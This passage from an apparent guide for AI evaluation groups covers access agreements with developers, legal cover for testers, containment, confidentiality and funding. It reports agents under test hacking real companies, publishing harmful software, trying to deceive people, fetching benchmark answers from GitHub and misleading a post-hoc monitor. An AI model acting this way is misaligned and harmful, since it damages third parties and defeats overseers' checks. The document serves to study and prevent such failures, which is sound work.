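Anthropic has given METR's six researchers company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. It encourages employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. UA.News reports that METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and that Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can say what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

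These are the strongest terms of any agreement here. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station inspectors in the largest banks, but Anthropic agreed to METR's presence voluntarily, while a bank cannot ask its inspectors to leave.

#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI chose a different focus for each assessor. Apollo is investigating whether models try to subvert the safeguards on themselves or their successors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive relevant code, data and training records, and will be able to query models from different stages of training. OpenAI may withhold information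 for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

Transluce will assess OpenAI's alignment evaluations instead of running a full set of its own. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can ask for more and will report which requests OpenAI refused. A longer assessment with broader access is planned for early 2027.

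METR will set its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

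| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Duration | Unclear | Four months | Six weeks | Unclear | Unclear |
| Scope | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Attempts to subvert safeguards | Quality of alignment evaluations | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Monitoring and debugging of training |
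| Staff contact | Encouraged | Approved staff, and others on request | Approved researchers | None listed | Unclear |
| Redaction | Narrow categories only | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Unclear | Unclear |
| Publication | METR's own assessments, which Anthropic cannot block | Two reports, with an account of their limits | One report, with nothing on internal-only models | Unclear | Some findings |

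Two of OpenAI's terms could leave large gaps in the published reports. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, even though Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise before release. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see them, but the public will not.

Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can verify it independently. If an engineer said that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would ask OpenAI to confirm this or look for the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declined and the records were unavailable, Apollo could report that OpenAI declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions, but not the engineer's claim. The rule protects OpenAI from errors and gossip, but gives it a lot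 of control over evidence from its own staff.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI says its assessors receive some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. It describes the programme as a first phase that also supports its commitments under the White House Accord.

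Critics have focused on the assessors' limitations. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might learn about problems not recorded in formal documents. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

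OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Head Topics' copy of NPR's report. OpenAI also said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and request official statements about things they learn informally.

Mother Jones criticises OpenAI for approving individual assessors and setting different terms for each organisation. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the assessors describe the same restrictions. Screening people for security risks or conflicts of interest is reasonable, but a developer could use that power to keep out critics. An evaluator should therefore be able to disclose that a developer rejected a member of its team.

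thezvi adds that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI's announcement also concedes that METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

The critics are right about the pledge itself. Transluce, which accepted OpenAI's terms and has no obvious reason to belittle its own project, says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. The assessments still have some value. Apollo and Transluce have the right to explain what they could not examine, which is a real improvement on the summer's test of OpenAI's monitoring.

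Access may have worsened since. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", which would be much narrower than the programme Apollo announced in November. The article does not say where Meinke made the remark, so the quote is weak evidence until Apollo publishes its report.

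#### The three dismissed researchers

OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's report about Hugging Face. thezvi writes that OpenAI ostensibly fired them for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration, and he leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. All three say the new programme retreats from Altman's promise and its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

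One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that during his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. The three know the company first-hand, but they are also in a dispute with it. The published facts are not enough to decide who is right about the dismissals.

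Either way, the dismissals could affect evaluators, because employees who are unsure what they may share will probably share less, and an evaluator may never learn what it missed. A developer can make staff less afraid to share by giving them written rules on what they can tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

### Legal protection for uninvited testers

A group that tests a public model without permission may face legal trouble. To find out whether a model will help with a crime, a tester has to ask for that help or try to trick the model into giving it. Developers' terms of service usually forbid this. Developers' automated systems may also mistake the tester for a criminal and close the account during the project.

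A developer could also sue for breach of contract or, in the United States, accuse the tester of breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Even if no developer does, a small group without a lawyer may decide not to publish.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing in good faith, provided they follow rules for reporting flaws. To keep developers from protecting only friendly researchers, independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies, and people who lost their accounts could appeal.

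A criminal might pretend to be a researcher, so a safe harbour has to depend on conduct as well as intentions. A tester might register the project in advance, use a separate account, avoid other people's data, and report dangerous findings privately before publishing. Someone who sells a working attack would lose the protection.

Developers have adopted parts of this idea. Signatories to the EU Code commit to giving independent evaluators access to released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also commit not to take legal or technical action against those evaluators over their findings, provided the evaluators meet certain conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid outsiders to break particular safeguards, though participants usually had to apply or be invited, and to follow confidentiality rules.

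These arrangements mainly help people the developer has accepted. Uninvited evaluators who investigate a different risk, such as whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, may still depend on the developer's goodwill. Before starting, they should read the terms of service, ask the developer for written permission, and get legal advice if the test involves breaking safeguards. If the developer does not reply, an open-weight model is usually the safer choice, although its licence may also have restrictions.

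### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. Someone with access to token probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's design. A version without safety training could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack, and a list of weaknesses in a safety filter would help anyone trying to get around it. Evaluators who work with several companies could also carry ideas from one to another. According to the Reuters article in The Straits Times, AI companies worry that embedded staff could do this.

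Giving evaluators access also takes the developer's time. Its staff have to create accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, often in the weeks before a release, when they are busiest.

Charnock and colleagues suggest several remedies from other industries. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and let the evaluator use grey-box tools through an interface. Temporary accounts can expire automatically, limit each evaluator to what the work requires, and log the files it opens. A single liaison can handle questions, and a standard agreement can shorten negotiations. These measures make a leak less likely and easier to trace, but a researcher can still remember what they saw. Barring embedded staff from working at a rival for a few months may reduce that risk, but it would make recruitment harder.

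Evaluators, like developers, have information they need to keep private. If a developer can read a group's test questions, it could train its next model on them and make the test useless. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that access arrangements have to protect both sides, and they look at cryptography and special hardware as ways to do this.

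One option is a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The developer and evaluator agree on a program, then the developer loads the encrypted model and the evaluator loads the encrypted tests. The program runs the tests inside the enclave and releases only the score. A cryptographic proof could also show that a particular model produced a score, without revealing the model.

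Such tools are not ready to replace ordinary access. Charnock and colleagues say the tools need to handle large computations more efficiently, and that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. An evaluator that receives only a score would also miss the cheating and broken tasks that transcripts reveal. For now, a simpler protection is a contract that forbids the developer from storing or studying the tests, though the evaluator has to trust the developer to comply.

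### What to agree before starting

A developer has the most reason to make concessions to an evaluation group before announcing the evaluation. After that, the group has committed staff, and leaving would be awkward for both sides. A new group may have little bargaining power, but it can still decide which terms would make the work not worth doing.

The redaction clause needs particular care. A group could combine the best terms from the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements:

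The developer has ten business days to request the removal of customer data, legally privileged material or specific technical secrets. It may not request removal because a finding is unfavourable. The evaluator may state what kind of information it removed, whether it agreed with the removal, and how the removal affects its conclusions.

The deadline prevents the developer from delaying the report indefinitely. If the developer insists on approving the whole report, the group should at least keep the right to disclose that condition, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

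The group should also settle these points in writing:

- **Model versions.** Which versions the group will test, which safeguards are on, and how the developer will report changes made before release.
- **Usage.** How many tokens a minute the group gets for itself, and whether the developer will extend the window after an outage.
- **Information.** Which documents will arrive before testing starts, so that the group does not spend half its window reading them.
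- **Staff.** Whom the evaluators can interview, whether a manager will be present, and what happens when another employee approaches them.
- **Test materials.** Whether the developer can see, store or train on the group's tasks and results.
- **Unreleased models.** Whether the group can publish if the developer cancels the release or keeps the model for internal use.
- **Disputes.** Who decides when the two sides disagree. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee.
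- **Early termination.** Whether the group can publish what it has found so far, and say who ended the work, if the developer withdraws access.

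## Keeping tests contained and information confidential

An evaluation group needs working security before it tests a capable agent or accepts a developer's secrets. In 2026, several developers disclosed that models being tested had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic then paused external hacking evaluations of its unreleased models, so one evaluator's mistake can interrupt the work of others. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of security practices.

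A group has three duties:

- Contain the agent, so that it cannot affect anyone outside the test.
- Protect the developer's information, such as an unreleased model, its outputs and its release date.
- Control the publication of dangerous findings, such as a working method of attack.

Containing tests and keeping information confidential require separate safeguards, such as a sealed test environment to keep an agent off the internet and a confidentiality agreement to keep a researcher from mentioning a release date. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of outside access, including model theft, accidental exposure and access that continues after a project ends. All seven concern the developer's model and information, so a group could manage them well and still fail to contain an agent.

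### The open connection at Irregular

Irregular is a security-testing company that runs capture-the-flag exercises on simulated networks for AI developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Anthropic told its models in prompts that they had no internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

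One exercise had a second fault, because its fictional target company's name matched a real website's address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and broke into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. In a third, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

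Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published an account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs missed some runs with internet access. In August, it found a fourth incident, dating from January, among the missed runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

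OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had also exploited a real website that shared the fictional target's name. Meta confirmed its own incident the next day and, in a statement to CNN, attributed it to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). According to Willison, Google did not consider similar hacks by its model worth announcing, because the model did no harm and stopped each time it recognised a real company. But other evaluators can learn from harmless incidents too, if companies disclose them.

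Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have checked the connection beforehand and watched the logs, and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributed the choice of name to human oversight. The contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell who is legally liable. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*) that Irregular's account gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the fixes and offered no way to verify them. His criticism is fair, since Irregular also called the incidents rare without saying how many there were.

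The open connection only partly explains what the models did. Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but later concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When its researchers edited Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. An evaluator therefore cannot rely on the model to notice a mistake and stop.

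### Connections that evaluators left open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, including attempts to deceive real people. Nine of those 10 runs were from the 43 that used Mythos 5, and the other was from the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting harm. It ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the activity had started three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had built monitoring for the test itself.

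ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes two other failures. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents exploited an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages. Frontier Security, a US testing firm, blocked most of the web but left the code-sharing site GitHub reachable for package maintenance. The Chinese model Kimi K3 used GitHub to find the benchmark's answers.

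In all three cases, the opening was there so that agents or their computers could get software. A small group can avoid such an opening by installing everything the agent needs before the run and then disconnecting the environment. Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so a sealed test can be less realistic. A local copy of selected websites restores some realism. A small group should leave any test that needs the live internet to specialists.

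How often agents leave a test depends heavily on the test's design. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At that rate, the trainees in the dental practice project would have less than a 2.5% chance of an incident in their 250 runs, but they would expect unauthorised actions in about 20 of them at the institute's rate.

The trainees' riskiest runs might be the 25 on the five broken tasks. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other routes when they cannot complete a task. In some of the institute's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended task. So checking that every task can be solved makes a test safer as well as fairer.

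### Which controls changed

Anthropic now runs software that monitors its internal hacking evaluations in real time. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside evaluators to use a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) whose only outside connection is to the model. It asks them to verify this before every evaluation and to have the model look for ways out under close supervision.

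Anthropic recommends writing "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". If the model does have access, the second wording gives it a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for hacking tests, and is adding live monitoring and more checks that tasks work. OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing, including who approves internet access and how evaluators report incidents. Irregular is expanding its manual review and plans to recheck fictional names before each run. It may struggle to find the time for this, since clients typically want thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours.

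Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. A small group should at least monitor network connections, because a record of a connection does not depend on the model's reasoning.

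### METR's stolen key and probed systems

Outsiders can attack an evaluator too. METR (2026) disclosed in August that someone had stolen one of its keys, the passwords that let software use a model. In March, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server when a fault disabled the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. Over three weeks, the thief used about $600,000 in credits on public models.

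METR did not notice sooner because its own tests use models heavily and often produce strange errors. The developer had provided the credits free, so METR had no bill to check. METR also could not set a spending limit on the key. After finding the theft, METR replaced the server's keys, wiped the researcher's laptop, told the developer and had outside consultants check for further damage. It also tightened its rules on using personal equipment and added spending alerts where it could.

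In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to advanced models, probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff. METR shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated. During the same period, a fault in its public transcript viewer could have exposed unpublished data, including some from sensitive models that METR had stored there by accident. An independent researcher reported the fault, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the fault or seen private data. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

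In March, METR's division of data by sensitivity kept the thief from getting access to unreleased models, because the researcher had no access to them. The division failed in May because sensitive data was in the wrong place. METR had a SOC 2 Type I security certificate before both incidents, but that kind of audit examines the design of an organisation's controls on a particular date, so it cannot show that staff will keep following them.

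### METR's and Apollo's confidentiality rules

METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted to a single project. Only researchers working on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's outputs, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

METR also warns staff against confirming that they lack access to a model. If a researcher says "no" about three companies and declines to answer about a fourth, the listener can guess that METR has access to the fourth company's model.

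Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) is less detailed about daily practice but has a stricter default. Every new project starts at the highest level of privacy, and anyone who wants to lower it has to justify the change. METR shares its own methods and tasks more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of this work. METR's rules mainly protect other people's secrets, while Apollo's also cover dangers created by its own research. Apollo weighs benefits against risks before each experiment and promises never to train models for catastrophically dangerous behaviour.

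A small group could use Apollo's default along with METR's codenames and practice questions. Three levels are probably enough for five people. The group should give the peer reviewer access to the transcripts from the start, because a reviewer who can't read them would miss broken tasks.

### Publishing dangerous findings

Evaluators have no agreed rule on what to withhold. The AI Security Institute's summary of a discussion of third-party evaluation describes a tension between openness about methods and the risk that others will reproduce a dangerous ability, and calls the question unresolved. Apollo decides for each project how widely to share its work.

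The trainees could publish their agent's success rate, budget and general setup, but withhold the commands it used. If the agent found a previously unknown flaw in real dental software, they should tell the software's maker before publishing. The institute similarly notified GitHub before releasing its incident report.

Readers also need to know whether missing material affects the conclusions. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. A group can make the same kind of statement about its own omissions and about any removals its agreement with the developer allows.

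### A staged readiness checklist

| Stage | Suitable work | What the group needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Student project | Questions to released models, harmless coding tasks, analysis of published transcripts | A supervisor, a spending limit, and a disposable computer that lets an agent reach only the model |
| Isolated environment with a named safety lead | Hacking tasks on simulated networks, open-weight models without safety training, reviews of confidential documents | The checks below, a list of who may see what, and a rehearsed response to an incident |
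| Specialist organisation | Unreleased models with reduced safeguards, hacking tests on the live internet, biology tests that could produce usable instructions | Security staff, live monitoring, experts in the harm, and the developer's written agreement |

The dental practice project belongs in the middle stage. The most dangerous biology tests should go to organisations such as SecureBio, which publishes its own principles for assessing models.

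The safety lead must be able to stop any run without asking permission, and should not be someone whose deadline depends on that run. In Anthropic's four incidents, each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so nobody could have watched one from start to finish. The group needs a way to stop runs automatically and someone on call at night.

Before each batch of runs, the safety lead should confirm that the team has done the following:

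- Try to reach outside addresses from inside the environment, and check that every attempt fails.
- Keep the model's key where the agent cannot read it.
- Search for every fictional company name and web address to make sure that none is real.
- Solve each task by the intended route, using the agent's exact setup.
- State the permitted targets and actions in the prompt as instructions.
- Trigger the monitor deliberately, and check that it ends the run.
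- Write down whom to call at the developer and how to warn an affected organisation.
- Save transcripts and network logs somewhere the agent cannot change them.

The lead should also cancel accounts and keys when the project ends. A group can test its readiness by staging a fake escape on a Saturday night and timing the response. If the response takes much longer than the institute's one hour, the group should not yet run dangerous tasks overnight.

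### Shared secure facilities

Several small groups could share one secure facility instead of each paying for its own security engineer and isolated computers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure evaluation infrastructure as a priority. A shared facility could check every environment the same way and keep someone on call at all hours, which a group of five would struggle to do.

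One mistake at a shared facility could affect every group that uses it, as it did at Irregular. Suppose each of eight groups has a 3% chance of a serious failure in a year if it works alone, while a better-staffed shared facility has a 1% chance. Sharing the facility would reduce the expected number of affected groups from 0.24 to 0.08 a year. But a failure there could stop all eight at once, which would almost never happen if they worked separately. A facility that held several developers' secrets would also be a more attractive target for thieves.

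Separate evaluators are not necessarily safer. The Hugging Face and Kimi K3 incidents did not involve Irregular, and the institute had its own incident despite its size. A shared facility is therefore probably still the better choice for small groups, provided it limits how far a failure can spread. Each group should have its own keys, network and storage, and an outside tester should regularly try to get from one group's area into another's. The groups should also agree in advance which work can continue elsewhere if the facility closes.

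## Paying for evaluations and keeping control of them

A group has to cover security and other costs before it can publish a result. Whoever pays those costs may influence what the group tests, how long it can keep working and what it can tell the public. The group should therefore plan how to stay independent when it plans its income.

### A budget for one evaluation

Suppose a group wants to know whether a model can do software jobs that take a skilled person two working days. It writes 30 tasks of about 16 hours each. The budget below uses the same staff time as the earlier example, 30 junior weeks and four senior weeks, priced at $100 and $200 an hour. Most of the other prices are invented.

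| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,200 junior hours and 160 senior hours | $152,000 |
| Human baselines | 1,440 hours at $100 | $144,000 |
| Model use | 600 runs at $48 | $28,800 |
| Specialists | 80 hours at $250 | $20,000 |
| Security | Outside check of the test environment, and monitoring | $15,000 |
| Review | 60 hours of outside technical and legal review at $200 | $12,000 |
| Computing | Servers for the agents' environments | $10,000 |
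| Total | | $381,800 |

Redwood Research estimates that current models complete tasks at their time horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. A 16-hour task costs $1,600 in human time at $100 an hour, so one run costs about $48. Running each task five times for scoring takes 150 runs, and the group allows 450 more for elicitation and rerunning broken tasks. A run could cost much more if the agent gets stuck, so the group should also set a spending limit.

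Staff and human baselines account for more than three quarters of the total. Free credits from a developer would save less than 8%, even if they covered all the model use. Non-salary costs are $229,800, nearly four times the $60,000 assumed in the earlier example, mainly because of the baselines. A 15% reserve for mistakes would bring the total to about $439,000.

### What human baselines cost

The baseline figure assumes that three people attempt each task:

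30 tasks × 16 hours × 3 attempts = 1,440 hours

At $100 an hour, this costs $144,000. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an advertisement for people to attempt its tasks, offered the same hourly rate plus bonuses. A successful contractor earned an extra $50 for each hour the task took on average, and the fastest earned an extra $100 instead. If all three people succeed at a 16-hour task, they earn $4,800 in basic pay and $3,200 in bonuses. Thirty such tasks would cost $240,000.

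Greater expertise costs more. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR assumed $150 an hour for skilled work on speeding up a language model's training. At that rate, the 1,440 hours would cost $216,000 before any bonuses.

Some attempts will also be unusable. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers had professionals work in the same computing environment as the agents, and recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. The researchers kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460, or 62%. This is not a success rate, because they dropped attempts not only when the person failed, but also when the person broke the rules or had worked on a task outside the study. If our group kept the same share, its 90 attempts would give it about 56 usable times. To average three usable times per task, it would need about 145 attempts,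 which would cost $232,000 before bonuses.

Few evaluators have paid for this much human work on long tasks. The group would have 30 tasks of this length, while METR had five in mid-2026. METR has measured how long humans take on only a few of its long tasks and relies on estimates for the rest.

Three attempts still give an imprecise estimate of how long a task takes. METR averages times with the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to one very slow person than an ordinary average. For times of 8, 16 and 32 hours, the geometric mean is 16 and the ordinary average is about 19. If people's times typically differ from the average by a factor of two, a result of 16 hours from three attempts has a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 35 hours. METR's method also leaves out people who fail. If two people finish in ten hours and a third gives up after 40, the task counts as a ten-hour task, although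 many professionals might find it much harder.

A group with less money could measure ten tasks for $48,000 and ask experienced people to estimate the other 20. It should also have them estimate the ten measured tasks, before anyone knows the results. If the estimates for those ten are typically half the measured times, their estimates for the other 20 are probably too low as well.

Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence. For its work on faster training, METR interviewed two leading contributors to a public project and asked an AI model for a separate estimate. Both methods gave about 16 hours per 1% improvement, but METR stressed that the figure was very uncertain.

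Baselines will get more expensive as models improve, because the tasks have to get longer. If the group's next set takes people 32 hours per task, the same three attempts will cost $288,000. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities METR tracks were also getting harder to measure.

### A laboratory trial and an unpublished flaw

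Some questions need much more expensive evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work relevant to making a virus. The trial randomly assigned 153 people to use either language models or only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the main sequence of steps, so the trial found no significant benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its largest lead was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

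Those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the true effect of AI could be anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. A trial would need roughly 630 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Assuming, for illustration, that each participant costs $5,000 in supervision, materials and laboratory time, a trial of 630 people would cost $3.2 million, compared with $765,000 for 153.

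The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced. A funder should therefore save such trials for questions that cheaper tests cannot settle, such as whether a model that writes excellent protocols can help a beginner follow them.

EquiStamp's harder cybersecurity benchmark would be expensive because it needs unpublished software flaws, which Chris Canal estimates would cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. A single flaw would therefore cost more than a third of the baseline budget above. A flaw may also lose its value quickly. If the evaluator reports it to the software's maker, as it should, the maker will probably fix the flaw and publish a description, and later models may learn about it in training.

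Axios reports that one AI company dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. That would be much cheaper, but the evaluator would not know in advance which flaws existed, so if the model found nothing, the evaluator could not tell whether it lacked the ability or the software was secure. Looking for flaws in other people's live systems would also create the containment risks that Irregular's clients discovered.

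### Who controls the work under each kind of funding

An evaluator can pay these costs in several ways. The table gives the usual division of control, although a contract can change it.

| Source of money | Who chooses the subject | Who can stop the work | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic grant | Evaluator, within the donor's priorities | Donor, by not renewing | Usually nobody |
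| Developer fee | Developer, or both sides together | Developer | Developer, if the contract requires its approval |
| Free credits | Evaluator, within the provider's usage policy | Provider | Usually nobody, but the provider can refuse future credits |
| Government contract | Government agency | Government agency | Agency, if the contract or secrecy rules allow it |
| Pooled levy | The fund that collects it | The fund, or contributors if they pay voluntarily | Depends on the fund's rules |
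| Investment | The evaluator's managers and board | Board, or investors who refuse more money | Board |

A developer that supplies confidential access may also be able to block publication, whoever pays for the evaluation. Evaluators often combine several of these sources. METR, for example, uses donations, free credits and a government contract, and its donors include the UK's AI Security Institute. A group with several sources should go through the table for each project, because independence in one project does not guarantee it in another.

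### Three unpaid METR reports

METR's ban on donations from employees of the leading AI companies also covers gifts made at their direction. In her fundraising note, Elizabeth Barnes described a looser rule. METR would consider gifts from individual employees, except senior decision-makers, if such gifts made up less than half its funding. The stricter rule excludes some possible donors but makes METR's independence easier to explain.

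Three of METR's assessments from 2026 show how much control a developer can have without paying anything. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge its argument but not check the evidence behind it.

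Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their research, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

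McCandlish's safety argument is reasonable, but a company could also use it to justify hiding the most important evidence about its own speed. A government institute or a second evaluator could read the full version under a confidentiality agreement and publish whether it reached the same conclusions.

METR had more editorial freedom in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), because the four participating companies had no right to approve the report. But each company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its confidential information, so readers would not have known if a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing its results. METR also noted individual redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

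METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships affected the project. It had a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried to avoid prominent comparisons between companies. A good editor might make some of these choices anyway, so they don't prove bias.

Testing released models without the developer's involvement avoids most of these pressures, but METR does this only occasionally, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A funder who values independence could pay for evaluators to run these tests regularly, including the ordinary price of using the models.

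### Grants from Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has supported evaluation for several years. In a call for proposals due to close in April 2025, it expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million lasting six months to two years. Universities, nonprofits, companies and people starting new organisations could apply, although companies faced a higher standard.

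The smallest of these grants would pay for about half of the evaluation budgeted above, and the largest would pay for 13 such evaluations. An earlier call produced LAB-Bench, which covers biology research, and Cybench, which covers hacking. The British and American governments used these tests when they evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release.

The donor also influenced what was tested. New benchmarks had to test agents and abilities relevant to a global catastrophe, such as cyberattacks, AI research or undermining human oversight. The donor wanted tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days. These conditions were sensible for its purpose, but they excluded tests of whether chatbots encourage self-harm, for example.

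Short grants make it hard to keep testing. A group with a one-year grant may spend six months building a benchmark, test two models and then have to apply again just as the benchmark becomes useful. Longer grants with a budget for model use would help. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and runs the FrontierMath benchmark, lists in *Funders* a gift of about $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and $600,000 for computing in July. Epoch can use such money to avoid relying on a developer's credits. But the gift is so large that Epoch could have to cut a lot of work if Coefficient Giving lost interest.

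### Apollo's investors and mission seats

When Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, it raised money from investors to build products, starting with tools that monitor AI agents. It kept some donations for governance and research. It also paid the nonprofit that had housed it for the intellectual property it took with it, at a price set by an outside valuation firm, so that charitable assets did not pass to investors without payment.

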